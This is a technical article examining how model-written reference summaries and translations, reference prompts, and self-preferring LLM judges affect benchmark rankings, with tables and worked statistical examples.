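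The researchers wanted the summaries to differ because they believe no summary is uniquely correct. In their published example, about fruit and vegetable sales, only two of the three summaries include the agriculture minister's advice to shops and farmers.

The same example shows that careful commissioning doesn't prevent mistakes. The article says Norwegian production fell, but one summary says exports fell. Touileb and colleagues hoped the translators would catch errors, but the translation repeats this one. A candidate that copied the mistake would gain a matching word.

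They compare each candidate with all three references and keep the best match. They also try six prompts per language form and keep the one with the highest BERTScore. If they choose the prompt separately for each article, as the description suggests, each score is the best of 18 comparisons and overstates what one ordinary prompt would achieve.

Volunteers preferred the human summary to the model's in 138 of 146 comparisons. This is weak evidence about current models, because the models tested were open, had 7 to 13 billion parameters and had only been pretrained. Some of their summaries stopped mid-sentence, repeated the prompt or copied the article.

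The main drawback of commissioning summaries is the time it takes. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a freelance writer needs about 15 minutes to write one summary. At that rate, three summaries for each of the 63 articles would take 47 hours, and three for each of the 2,000 articles in Xu and colleagues' benchmark would take 1,500 hours.

### One draw from many acceptable summaries

Human-written references depend on the instructions their writers receive, just as model outputs depend on the prompt. Touileb and colleagues asked for bullet points, at most 700 characters, and answers to who, what, where, when and why. They took the idea for these guidelines from prompts that a large Norwegian media company uses to generate summaries.

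A single reference is therefore one draw from many acceptable texts, whether a person or a model wrote it. How much this matters for a ranking depends on whether the draws are independent. Suppose that changing an article's reference shifts the ROUGE-1 gap between two systems by a standard deviation of 10 points. If the choices are independent across N articles, the standard deviation of the average gap is

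10 / √N

or 1 point for 100 articles and 0.22 for 2,000. With 100 articles, luck in the choice of references could easily reverse a one-point lead. With 2,000, it almost certainly wouldn't.

This calculation fails if one writer, one set of guidelines or one prompt produces every reference, because adding articles won't remove the advantage of systems that happen to share the references' style. Casola and colleagues drew the references separately for each text, so their rankings mixed the writers' styles. Using one writer throughout might have changed the rankings more. An evaluator can check by ranking the systems separately with each writer's complete set of references, as can be done with references from discarded prompts.

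## A news benchmark whose reference summaries were written by models

Xu and colleagues used model-written references because they distrusted the summaries that came with existing datasets. Their 2,000 articles come in equal parts from CNN/DailyMail, XSum, Newsroom and BBC2024. They collected BBC2024 from the first three months of 2024 because models may have seen the older articles in training. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Llama2-70B-Chat each summarised every article, using the same prompt and greedy decoding. The benchmark covers the 19 small models and two older systems built for summarisation, Pegasus-Large and Brio.

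### Better agreement with human ratings

Xu and colleagues tested the new references on three existing collections of human-rated summaries. They ranked the systems in each collection by BERTScore, first using the original references and then the model-written ones, and compared each ranking with the ranking from human ratings. The table gives Kendall's tau for relevance, meaning how well a summary captures the important content.

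| Rated summaries | Original references | Qwen's references | Llama's references |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| XSum | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| SummEval | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

(The paper gives the last average as 0.74, but its three values average 0.747.)

These are large gains. The XSum values are consistent with 17 systems, which form 136 pairs. BERTScore put 53 of those pairs in the wrong order with the original references, but only 23 to 25 with the model-written ones.

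The results for coherence, or how well a summary hangs together, are much less convincing. BERTScore's average tau rose only from 0.53 to 0.59 with Qwen's references and 0.58 with Llama's. On XSum, agreement fell for all three metrics:

| Metric, XSum coherence | Original references | Qwen's references | Llama's references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
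| BLEURT | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

For ROUGE-L, the number of pairs in the wrong order rose from 22 to 34 or 43. This may be because the original XSum references are single sentences. A one-sentence summary is unlikely to be incoherent, so summaries that resembled the original references may also have received high coherence ratings. Xu and colleagues do not discuss the increase.

This is good evidence for using these references with BERTScore to measure relevance. But every reference in the test came from a single prompt, so the gain may depend partly on that prompt's wording.

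### Changing the candidates' prompt

Xu and colleagues varied the prompt given to five candidate models on the BBC2024 articles. Prompt 1 is the benchmark's usual short instruction. Prompt 2 adds the two sentences about a "helpful summary assistant" and is the prompt used to generate the references. Prompt 3 adds four guidelines to Prompt 1, such as to use clear and simple language. All three ask for two sentences. The table gives BERTScore against Llama's references, with the average word count in brackets. "Ins" marks the instruction-trained version of a model.

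| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Ins | 74.95 (70) | 74.94 (67) | 75.12 (61) |
| Phi-3-Mini | 73.72 (51) | 73.27 (57) | 73.83 (65) |
| Llama3.2-1B-Ins | 72.55 (63) | 72.16 (60) | 67.53 (58) |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Ins | 71.97 (41) | 69.74 (99) | 72.30 (53) |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Ins | 68.64 (65) | 60.31 (150) | 62.46 (151) |

The two best models' scores hardly changed with Prompt 2, but Qwen2-0.5B-Ins lost more than eight points. Its summaries became more than twice as long, while the share that agreed with the article stayed at about 90%. It therefore probably lost points for extra text rather than false statements. Using the same prompt that produced the references did not help the candidates, since all five scored at least slightly lower with Prompt 2 than with Prompt 1.

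Prompt 3 reversed the order of two models. Llama3.2-1B-Ins led Qwen2-1.5B-Ins by 0.58 points with Prompt 1 and trailed it by 4.77 with Prompt 3. If the gap between two models varied from article to article with a standard deviation of ten points, its standard error over 500 articles would be

10 / √500 ≈ 0.45

Chance could then easily explain the original lead, but not the later deficit. Length doesn't explain the deficit either, because Llama3.2-1B-Ins wrote summaries of about the same length each time.

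Liu and colleagues gave their five large models the same prompt on each dataset, so that differences would reflect the models' abilities. Xu and colleagues' results show that this precaution has limits, because anyone who tested only Prompt 3 would conclude that Qwen2-1.5B-Ins was clearly the better of the two small models.

### Changing the reference author

Phi-3-Mini came first on XSum and CNN/DailyMail when Qwen had written the references. Llama3.2-3B-Ins came first on both when Llama had written them. The margins were all below half a point, so these are near-ties. Averaging over the four datasets gives a clearer view of how the reference author affects each model's score:

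| Model | Qwen's references | Llama's references | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Ins | 74.07 | 74.75 | +0.68 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 74.01 | 74.02 | +0.01 |
| Llama3.2-1B-Ins | 71.72 | 72.60 | +0.88 |
| Gemma-1.1 | 70.68 | 71.77 | +1.09 |
| Phi-2 | 70.17 | 71.22 | +1.05 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 68.31 | 69.45 | +1.14 |

Qwen2-0.5B gained the most from Llama's references, and Gemma-1.1 and Phi-2 also gained more than either Llama model in the table, so these gains are not evidence that Llama's references favour Llama models. The choice of reference writer did matter at the top of the ranking. Llama3.2-3B-Ins led by 0.73 points with Llama's references and by only 0.06 with Qwen's, so its overall first place depends almost entirely on Llama's references.

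The rest of the ranking was very stable. When all 21 systems are ranked by their averages, changing the author reverses only 2 of 210 pairs (tau = 0.98), both involving models less than half a point apart. It was still reasonable for Xu and colleagues to average over two authors, because this reduces the influence of either one's habits.

The two models that wrote the references were similar in size and age, so a choice between less similar models might have mattered more. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, GPT-5's summaries scored 81.7 for completeness and GPT-4.1-nano's scored 42.6. References from those two models would contain very different amounts of information.

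### Why a better summary can score lower

Xu and colleagues also compared the best small models with larger ones on BBC2024, using reference summaries written by Llama. A separate model checked whether each summary agreed with its article.

| Model | BERTScore | Agrees with article | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B-Ins | 76.06 | 95.8% | 71 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Ins | 74.95 | 95.6% | 70 |
| Qwen2-7B-Ins | 74.71 | 95.6% | 59 |
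| Qwen2-72B-Ins | 73.78 | 98.4% | 86 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 73.72 | 97.6% | 51 |

Qwen2-72B-Ins wrote the longest summaries and had the fewest factual problems, but it scored lower than a model with 3 billion parameters. Its summaries may have been worse in some way that the table doesn't show. They could also have been better and still scored lower, because a similarity metric gives its highest score to a copy of the reference, and any improvement makes a summary less similar to it.

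Word overlap is the easiest way to see this. Suppose a candidate contains all n words of the reference and adds k words about another important fact. Its recall is 1 and its precision is n/(n + k), so

F1 = 2n / (2n + k)

A candidate that contains all 60 words of a reference plus 20 extra words has an F1 of 0.86. A second candidate that leaves out six of the reference's words and adds nothing has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95, so the less informative summary scores higher. BERTScore penalises the extra words less, but they usually still lower precision.

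*Information Satisfaction* (2026) tested metrics on deliberately altered summaries and found that no reference-based metric could reliably distinguish partial summaries from complete ones. *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation* (2024) scored several kinds of text against reference questions. All five metrics it tested gave the highest average score to sentences that copied a reference's wording but weren't questions. ROUGE-L scored these sentences 6% higher than valid new questions written by human annotators.

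The cap matters most when candidates are better than the reference author, which is now common in machine translation. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined expert ratings from WMT, an annual translation competition. In 2024, the best system outscored the human reference in all three language pairs that experts rated. Something similar could easily happen in Xu and colleagues' comparison, since Llama2-70B-Chat is older than both Llama3-70B-Ins and Qwen2-72B-Ins.

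This weakens their claim that the best small models summarise as well as models of 70 billion parameters. Scores of 74 and 75 mean that two models are about equally close to Llama2's summaries, but one might omit facts that the reference includes while the other adds facts that it lacks. The factual check does not have this problem, because it uses the article instead of a reference, and Phi-3-Mini did well on it. But factual consistency is not enough to make a good summary. Pegasus-Large passed the same check on 99.9% of articles, largely by copying sentences, and averaged only 62 on BERTScore.

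Xu and colleagues could make the scores easier to interpret by scoring Qwen's reference summaries against Llama's, as if Qwen were a candidate. This would take little extra work because they already have both sets of summaries. A small model's score of 75 would be impressive if the 72-billion-parameter Qwen also got only 75, but it would look much less like parity if Qwen got 85.

### Five models and twenty articles

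Xu and colleagues also had six human annotators rate the relevance of five models' summaries of 20 BBC2024 articles on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Average human rating | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Ins | 4.23 | 75.15 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 4.20 | 73.14 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 3.17 | 69.85 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 2.08 | 66.36 |
| Bloom-560M | 1.37 | 46.30 |

The two rankings are identical, so tau is 1. With five models, a random order would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching the human one. BERTScore can separate a good summariser from a poor one.

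The test is much less informative about close competitors. The top two models differ by only 0.03 in human ratings, and three of the six annotators favored each model on average. If one annotator had rated Phi-3-Mini slightly higher, tau would have been 0.8. BERTScore puts the same two models two points apart, so readers may not notice any difference between models with a two-point gap.

The five models in the comparison of small models with larger ones score within 2.4 points of each other. This is too close to rank them with any confidence, so Qwen2-72B-Ins's low position is weak evidence against it. The annotators rated none of the larger models. They would have needed to compare a small model's summaries directly with a large model's to support the claim of parity, ideally on far more than 20 articles.

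### Mistakes in the reference

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a small model could score undeservedly well by making the same mistake as the reference. Suppose the reference gets a fact wrong in 5% of articles, and one system repeats the error while its rival gets the fact right. If agreeing with the reference adds ten points on each of those articles, the first system gains half a point on the benchmark average, far more than the 0.06 points that separated the top two models with Qwen's references. Using references from two models halves this gain if only one of them makes the mistake, but doesn't reduce it if both do.

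The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), which has model-written answers to engineering questions, argues that systematic errors affect all models equally and so do not distort rankings. That holds only if all models are equally likely to share the errors. The distortion was unequal in at least one setting, search evaluation, where *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that systems based on language models often did too well on test collections that language models had helped to build.

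Kim and colleagues inserted seven kinds of error into human-edited translations and used these as references to evaluate nine translation systems. For five kinds of error, including added or removed negations, at most 2 of the 36 pairs of systems changed order. This supports the argument that many reference errors are harmless to a ranking, even when they occur throughout the test set.

When the references had the wrong names, up to 8 of 36 pairs changed order under chrF, a metric that counts shared character sequences, and up to 7 did under BERTScore. However, chrF scores were also an average of 43 points higher against these references, although replacing a name should make a reference less similar to a correct translation. The gain was largest when the fewest names changed. GPT-5.5 produced the altered references, and it may have rewritten more than the names and made the text more like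 machine translation. If so, the change in style partly explains the changes in ranking.

Kim and colleagues also looked at naturally occurring errors by human translators. Correct German translations averaged 59.9 on chrF when the reference was sound and 52.2 when it contained an error. But a metric that does not use the reference also gave lower scores when the reference contained an error, which suggests that those sentences were harder.

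### Length and style as the standard

The reference prompt also sets a standard for length and style. Xu and colleagues asked for two sentences, while *References Matter* gives a prompt for three-sentence summaries of the same kind of CNN/DailyMail articles. Both are reasonable, but they would probably favour different candidates, because a summary loses precision if it is much longer than the reference and recall if it is much shorter.

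Xu and colleagues report length separately because they consider BERTScore insensitive to it, but *Information Satisfaction* found that changing the length of summaries without changing their content shifted scores under ROUGE, BERTScore and most of the LLM judges' criteria. Xu and colleagues' own results also suggest that length affects scores. Models that scored above 70 mostly wrote 50 to 70 words, and Qwen2-0.5B-Ins lost eight points when its summaries grew to 150 words. Very long summaries from weak models also tend to ramble, so length is only part of the reason for their lower scores.

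The prompt's wording does not determine the standard by itself, because the model writing the references may not follow it. Llama's reference for the Manchester City match has four sentences and 77 words, although the prompt asked for two sentences. A candidate that followed the instruction might therefore score lower than one that also wrote four sentences. To understand what the benchmark rewards, readers need the average length of the references and a few examples, as well as the reference prompt.

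### Checks in other benchmarks

Other recent benchmarks have checked their model-written references in several ways. *Introducing Spotlight* (2025), which is about short texts that highlight a document's most interesting points, used GPT-4 to summarise every article in its datasets. The summaries went through three automatic checks and then a manual one. For each of four datasets, an annotator also summarised 60 articles. GPT-4's summaries were similar enough to the annotators' that the paper calls them a suitable replacement.

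This is more checking than Xu and colleagues report, but a model-written reference that is similar to one person's summary could still lead to a different ranking of systems. The evaluators could test this directly by scoring every system twice on the articles with the 60 human summaries, once with each kind of reference, and comparing the rankings.

*Lit2Vec* (2026) includes a benchmark for very short summaries of chemistry papers, with reference summaries written by GPT-4o. The project's own fine-tuned model beat bart_large_cnn, an older summariser, by 19 points on ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, but by only 4 points on BERTScore. The two scales are not comparable, but we would expect a large ROUGE-1 advantage if the fine-tuned model had learned the references' style. *Lit2Vec* notes that its best outputs closely match GPT-4o's summaries in structure and specificity. If the training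 summaries also came from GPT-4o, the comparison partly measures how well each system imitates GPT-4o, which the older model was not trained to do.

The ERI benchmark uses the candidates' scores to look for wrong reference answers. If strong models score badly on an item and weaker models do well, the reference may be wrong. This happened on fewer than 0.1% of items. The check takes little effort and could catch an unusual mistake, but it would miss any mistake that appears in both the reference and the strong models' answers. It would also be hard to use for summaries, where a strong model can score badly just by choosing different facts.

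*Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark for turning scientific papers into policy briefs, tested whether using OpenAI's o3 to generate material for one task had given other OpenAI models an advantage. When DeepSeek-R1 generated the material instead, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both lost 10 to 12 points, and DeepSeek-V3 stayed ahead. The test compared only these two models, so only one pair could have changed order. It is more useful as evidence that absolute scores depended heavily on which model had written the material.

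### Randomness from one run to the next

A model can also write a different reference when the prompt stays the same. Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026), in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, had three small models summarise 32 documents each from news, medicine and law. The models summarised each document 100 times with the same prompt and their default sampling settings. For one CNN/DailyMail article, the BERTScore of Llama-3.2-3B's summaries ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

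Factual accuracy varied even more. Summaries were scored from 0 to 1 for agreement with the news article, and each of the three models had at least one article for which its best summary scored near 1 and its worst near 0. A single reference generated for such an article could be faithful or very poor.

These ranges describe extremes, so the standard deviation better describes ordinary variation. For another news article, it was 0.017 for Gemma 3 and 0.035 for Llama and Qwen, or about 2 to 4 points on the 100-point scale. If variation were independent across articles, a standard deviation of 3.5 points per article would shrink to about 0.16 points in an average over 500 articles.

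Randomness is therefore a serious problem for a user who reads one summary but a small one for a large benchmark, and Xu and colleagues avoided most of it by decoding greedily. A change of prompt, however, can shift all 500 summaries in the same direction, as when Qwen2-0.5B-Ins's summaries became long-winded.

### The missing experiment

Xu and colleagues used Prompt 2 for every reference summary, both in the comparison with human ratings and in the benchmark. Their results therefore cannot show whether "Summarize the news in two sentences" gives the same ranking as other prompts, such as "Summarize the news in about 50 words" or "List the most important facts in the article".

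Finding out would require crossing three choices: the reference prompt, the reference author and the candidates' prompt. With three reference prompts, two authors and three candidate prompts, there would be 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 rankings of the same models. For two models A and B, the important quantity is how much the gap between them changes between settings 1 and 2:

change = (A₁ − B₁) − (A₂ − B₂)

The published tables already give values for two of the choices, using the pairs of models discussed above:

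| What changes | Models A and B | First gap | Second gap | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate prompt (1 to 3) | Qwen2-1.5B-Ins, Llama3.2-1B-Ins | −0.58 | +4.77 | 5.35 |
| Reference author (Qwen to Llama) | Phi-3-Mini, Llama3.2-3B-Ins | −0.06 | −0.73 | 0.67 |
| Reference prompt | – | – | – | Unknown |

These pairs are among the most affected, so the figures are not typical. But they suggest that the candidates' prompt can matter much more than the choice between two similar authors. The effect of the reference prompt could be closer in size to either of these, because a small change of wording might leave the references almost the same, while a request for a different length could affect every article.

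Even a partial version of the experiment would be useful. The candidate summaries could stay the same, as in the test with discarded prompts, and adding two reference prompts would require only 8,000 new references (2 prompts × 2 authors × 2,000 articles).

No study of summarisation seems to have run the full experiment, though several have varied who or what wrote the references. *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems* (2024) replaced human references with translations by the commercial system DeepL and found that metrics remained about as accurate across three language pairs. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gave references to LLM judges. Pairs of judges agreed 81.4% of the time with references by GPT-4o, up from 76.6% without references, and references by other strong models also worked. The judges were also more accurate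 with references. Higher agreement alone would be weak evidence of quality, because judges would also agree more if they all trusted the same wrong reference.

The closest study is on translation. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, built references for 3,277 documents in the 2026 WMT competition. Seven models translated the documents with up to five prompt variants each, giving 26 combinations of model and prompt. The basic prompt was the organisers' instruction, and other variants added an analysis of the source text, five worked examples, or a description of an accompanying image or video. Automatic quality metrics then helped select one translation per document.

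The prompts had little effect on the strongest models' average quality. On an error scale from 0 to 25, GPT-5.5 improved from 4.74 to 4.45 when it analysed the text first, but did not improve with further additions. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly worse, going from 4.47 to 4.56. The prompts affected weaker models much more. EuroLLM-22B produced 3,209 usable translations with the basic prompt but only 2,754 with the analysis added, mostly because it wrote in the wrong script. As with Qwen2-0.5B-Ins, a longer prompt harmed a weak model most. Small changes of wording may therefore matter less when a strong model writes a benchmark's references, though they could change style without changing average quality.

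Kanojia and colleagues also compared their references with human ones on 1,363 segments. They ranked 30 systems by chrF with each set and measured agreement with human ratings. Tau was 0.83 with the model-written references and 0.82 with the human ones, so the two worked equally well. In the wider results, however, GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the references, ranked first of all systems by chrF but only eighth by human ratings.

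The selected references mix models and prompts, so these results do not isolate the effect of either. Kanojia and colleagues did not report a separate ranking for each reference prompt, but they have released the model and prompt used for every reference, along with the scores of the rejected candidates. Researchers with the full sets of translations could score the competing systems against the output of one prompt at a time, then one model at a time, and see whether switching prompts or switching models changes the ranking more.

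## Models that judge or resemble the references

In the translation study by Kanojia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 ranked much higher by chrF than by human ratings, perhaps because it had written some of the references. chrF counts the characters that a translation shares with a reference, and a model's translations tend to resemble references that the same model wrote. A model may get a similar advantage when it judges its own outputs or writes the test questions. But it may also score higher because it is better than its rivals, which is hard to rule out in many studies of self-preference.

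### Human summaries against machine summaries

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges choose between human and machine summaries of the same article. They took 562 articles from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum with human summaries of 95 to 105 words, and asked five models for summaries of about 100 words. With some extra rewrites, this gave 6,744 machine summaries. Nine judges, most with 1 to 12 billion parameters, made more than 94,000 judgements.

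Each judge saw every pair of summaries in both orders. A summary won only if the judge chose it both times. If the judge chose a different summary each time, the result was a tie. The researchers measured the overlap between the two summaries by averaging two ROUGE scores and two BLEU scores.

The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. All but the smallest judge preferred the machine summary more strongly when the two summaries shared fewer words. Mistral-7B, for example, chose the machine summary in fewer than 25% of pairs with an overlap above 0.5. Ties became more common as overlap rose, with the larger judges tending to pick the last summary and the smaller ones the first.

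Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because a judge has little besides position to choose by when two summaries are nearly identical. The high-overlap pairs were also made differently. Ordinary machine summaries never scored above 0.55 for overlap, so the researchers filled the upper range by having models rephrase the human summary while keeping its long phrases.

The preference for machine summaries at low overlap is more interesting, especially as it extended to summaries by a model with only 1 billion parameters. But the study had no human raters, so it can't show that the judges were wrong, and readers in earlier studies also gave CNN/DailyMail's bullet points low ratings. To settle the question, people would have to compare the same pairs. If they chose the machine summary 60% of the time and the judges chose it 90% of the time, the 30-point gap would be evidence of bias. The bias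 would mostly be towards machine text in general, since the judges usually saw another model's summary rather than their own.

### Metrics built on the candidate's own model

Before LLM judges became common, metrics such as BARTScore, T5Score and GPTScore graded a summary by its log-likelihood under a language model, given either the article or a human reference. If the model that wrote a summary also scores it against the same article, it largely repeats the calculation that produced the summary, so a high score is unsurprising.

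Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2024), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, tested 20 evaluators of this kind on summaries of 500 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The evaluators tended to give higher scores to summaries from their own underlying model, especially when the evaluator and summariser also matched in size and fine-tuning. The bias was much stronger when the evaluators used the article rather than a human reference, probably because the reference breaks the repetition.

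Length explains some of the high scores. Most BARTScore and GPTScore evaluators favoured longer summaries, and BART models wrote some of the longest. However, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting for length made it harder to pick out the best summaries in SummEval, because longer summaries also had higher human ratings.

These results are mostly of historical interest because they come from older models such as BART, T5, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Today's judges usually write a verdict instead of reporting a probability, so their self-preference needs separate tests.

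### Telling favouritism from quality

A judge that votes for its own answers 80% of the time against a weak rival may not be biased if its answers are better 80% of the time. Researchers therefore need an outside measure of quality. Some use tasks with checkable answers, while *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three other models as "gold" judges. Either method identifies the cases where the judge's own answer was worse, so that a vote for it would be a mistake.

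A mistaken vote is still not necessarily favouritism. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. The opponent stays the same. Then

excess = P(vote for own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer)

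The table gives some of their results. The first two number columns are percentages and percentage points.

| Judge and task | Votes for own inferior answer | Excess | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 39.1 | 6.8 | 2,038 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0 | 19.3 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2 | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4, XSum summaries | 47.2 | −22.8 | 104 |

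Llama-3.1-8B chose its own inferior answers 39% of the time, but it also chose other models' inferior answers 32% of the time. Across all 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline. This excess was often larger in bigger models.

On news summaries, the excess was negative, so GPT-4 voted for its own losing summaries less often than for other models' losing summaries. This doesn't show that GPT-4 is biased against itself, because the other models' summaries may have lost more narrowly. GPT-5, which has the same developer as GPT-4, also decided which summaries lost. If it favoured GPT-4's summaries, only the worst of them would have lost, which would lower the excess.

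Other studies suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the model. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored its own summaries higher than other judges did, while Llama-3.1-70B scored its own lower. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Replacing a judge with a related model may therefore not remove the bias.

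Evaluators should at least hide who wrote each answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when judges didn't know whose work they were scoring. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered the score, regardless of who made it. The judges rated selections instead of freely written text, so they had no writing style to go by. The style of a summary could still reveal its author, even with the name hidden.

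### Benchmarks that a candidate wrote

A model can also gain an advantage before anyone judges its answers, by writing the questions or the answer key. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write their own benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding, and compared the results with the human-made benchmarks MATH and MMLU-Pro. Because some benchmarks are harder than others, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of all seven:

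self-bias = relative accuracy on own benchmark − relative accuracy on human benchmark

The average was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model with average accuracy on the human mathematics benchmark would typically score about 10% above average on its own benchmark.

They then changed one part of the benchmark at a time. For example, to test the answer key, they kept the human-written questions and used answers generated by the model.

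| What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

(The parts overlap, so they add up to more than the total. OpenAI's o3-mini also stood in for human annotators in the test of question choice.)

The answer key matters most because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80% of open questions correctly, and model A writes the key. If A gives the same answer again 90% of the time, it scores 90%. If B's mistakes are independent of A's and never match them, B scores only 64% (0.8 × 0.8). A therefore leads by 26 points, although the two models are equally accurate and nobody has deliberately favoured A.

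Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias by letting each model revise its answer key after seeing the other models' answers, having the models reword one another's questions, and giving less weight to benchmarks that disagreed with the rest. The average correlation with the human benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, ran a similar test on translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for each of six language directions, and all three translated every text. The researchers ranked the translations from 1 to 3 and calculated

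self-bias = rank on own benchmark − average rank on the other two models' benchmarks

A negative number means the model did better on its own benchmark. The first two rows below are averages over four directions into English, from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo.

| Setting | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, model wrote the texts only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Into English, model wrote and judged | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |
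| English to Bemba, model wrote and judged | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| English to Aymara, model wrote and judged | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.07 |

In the first row, an independent metric scored the translations. Most of Claude's advantage appeared only when Claude was also the judge. The models ranked themselves first on average for translations into English, but showed hardly any self-bias when the source texts were in English.

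The researchers attribute the difference to weak writing in the rarer languages. Heavy repetition affected 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's, and a model translated its own repetitive texts better than its rivals did. Selecting the 50 most varied texts out of 200 reduced the bias that arises when a model translates texts it wrote. But self-bias can also occur in widely used languages. When the models wrote and judged chatbot requests, GPT-4.1 ranked itself about 0.2 places too high in English, Korean and Bemba alike.

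This measure probably exaggerates each model's bias, because ranks are relative. If three equally good models each put themselves first and the others joint second, each gets a rank of 1 from itself and 2.5 from its rivals. The fair rank is 2. The measured bias is therefore −1.5, but the model moved itself up by only one place, and the other half place comes from its rivals' biases. The scoring used no references, so the results are about writing the questions and judging the answers.

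Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, found that models had no advantage on benchmarks generated by their own family. Models from four families each generated 700 problems, such as finding the sentence that doesn't fit in a passage, and 12 models answered them. No family had the top model on its own benchmark. For each benchmark, the researchers subtracted the average accuracy of all the other models from that of the family that generated it. The difference was close to zero for three families and 2 points for Claude.

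The index doesn't adjust for how good the models are, but the published averages over all four benchmarks allow a rough adjustment:

| Family | Lead over other models, all benchmarks | Lead on own benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 9.1 | −0.5 | −9.6 |
| Gemini | −3.0 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude | −6.9 | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

The average difference is still less than one point, so model families have no general advantage on their own benchmarks. But the Claude models did much better than usual on Claude's benchmark, and the GPT models did much worse than usual on GPT's, so an index near zero doesn't rule out an effect on a particular family.

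The design also disadvantages the model that wrote a problem, because that model tried to solve it and the problem normally entered the benchmark once the model failed. This could hide an advantage that the model would have on its own problems in an ordinary model-written test.

None of these experiments tests reference summaries. The closest evidence is the news benchmark, where references by Llama did not especially favour Llama models. Wrong answer keys had a large effect, but this may not carry over to summaries, because a summary has no single correct answer for the author to repeat. An author's habits of style and content selection could still matter.

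### Correcting scores with a human-checked subset

Model-written references can misrank models even without favouritism, which is another reason to check them against human ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that using a model's answers as references can reverse the ranking of models better than it. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and evaluators use its answers as the key. Candidate A gets the same 80 right plus ten more, and candidate B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. A agrees with the key on 90 questions, including the ten that A and the key both get wrong, while B agrees on only 85, so B ranks below A despite being more accurate.

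A small set of human references can correct such errors on average. The evaluator scores the candidate against the model's references on every article, then also scores it against human references on a random subset:

corrected score = average model-based score on all articles + average (human-based − model-based) on the subset

Suppose a candidate averages 74 on 2,000 articles when scored against model-written references. On a random 100 of those articles, it scores 3 points lower on average against human-written references. The corrected score is 74 + (−3) = 71.

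This estimates what the candidate would have scored with human references for all 2,000 articles. It doesn't directly measure quality, because the 3 points may reflect a difference in style between people and the model as well as mistakes in the model's references. The subset must be random, because a difference measured only on articles where the model's reference looks suspicious won't apply to the rest.

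Each candidate also needs its own correction. If a second candidate scores 73 with model references and 1 point less with human ones, its corrected score is 72 and it ranks above the first. If both candidates scored 3 points less with human references, the order would stay the same.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the small subset. Let σₘ be the standard deviation of the model-based scores and σ_d that of the differences. With N articles in total and n in the subset,

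standard error ≈ √(σₘ²/N + σ_d²/n)

This treats the subset as a separate sample, which makes little difference here. If σₘ is 10 and σ_d is 8, the standard error is √(0.05 + 0.64) ≈ 0.83, and the 95% interval is about 69.4 to 72.6. Adding 18,000 more articles with model references would only lower the standard error to 0.80, because the uncertainty about the difference would remain.

Using the 100 human references alone would give a standard error of 1.0 if those scores also had a standard deviation of 10. The correction therefore helps only a little. If the two kinds of score were unrelated, it would increase the standard error to about 1.4, because σ_d would be about 14.

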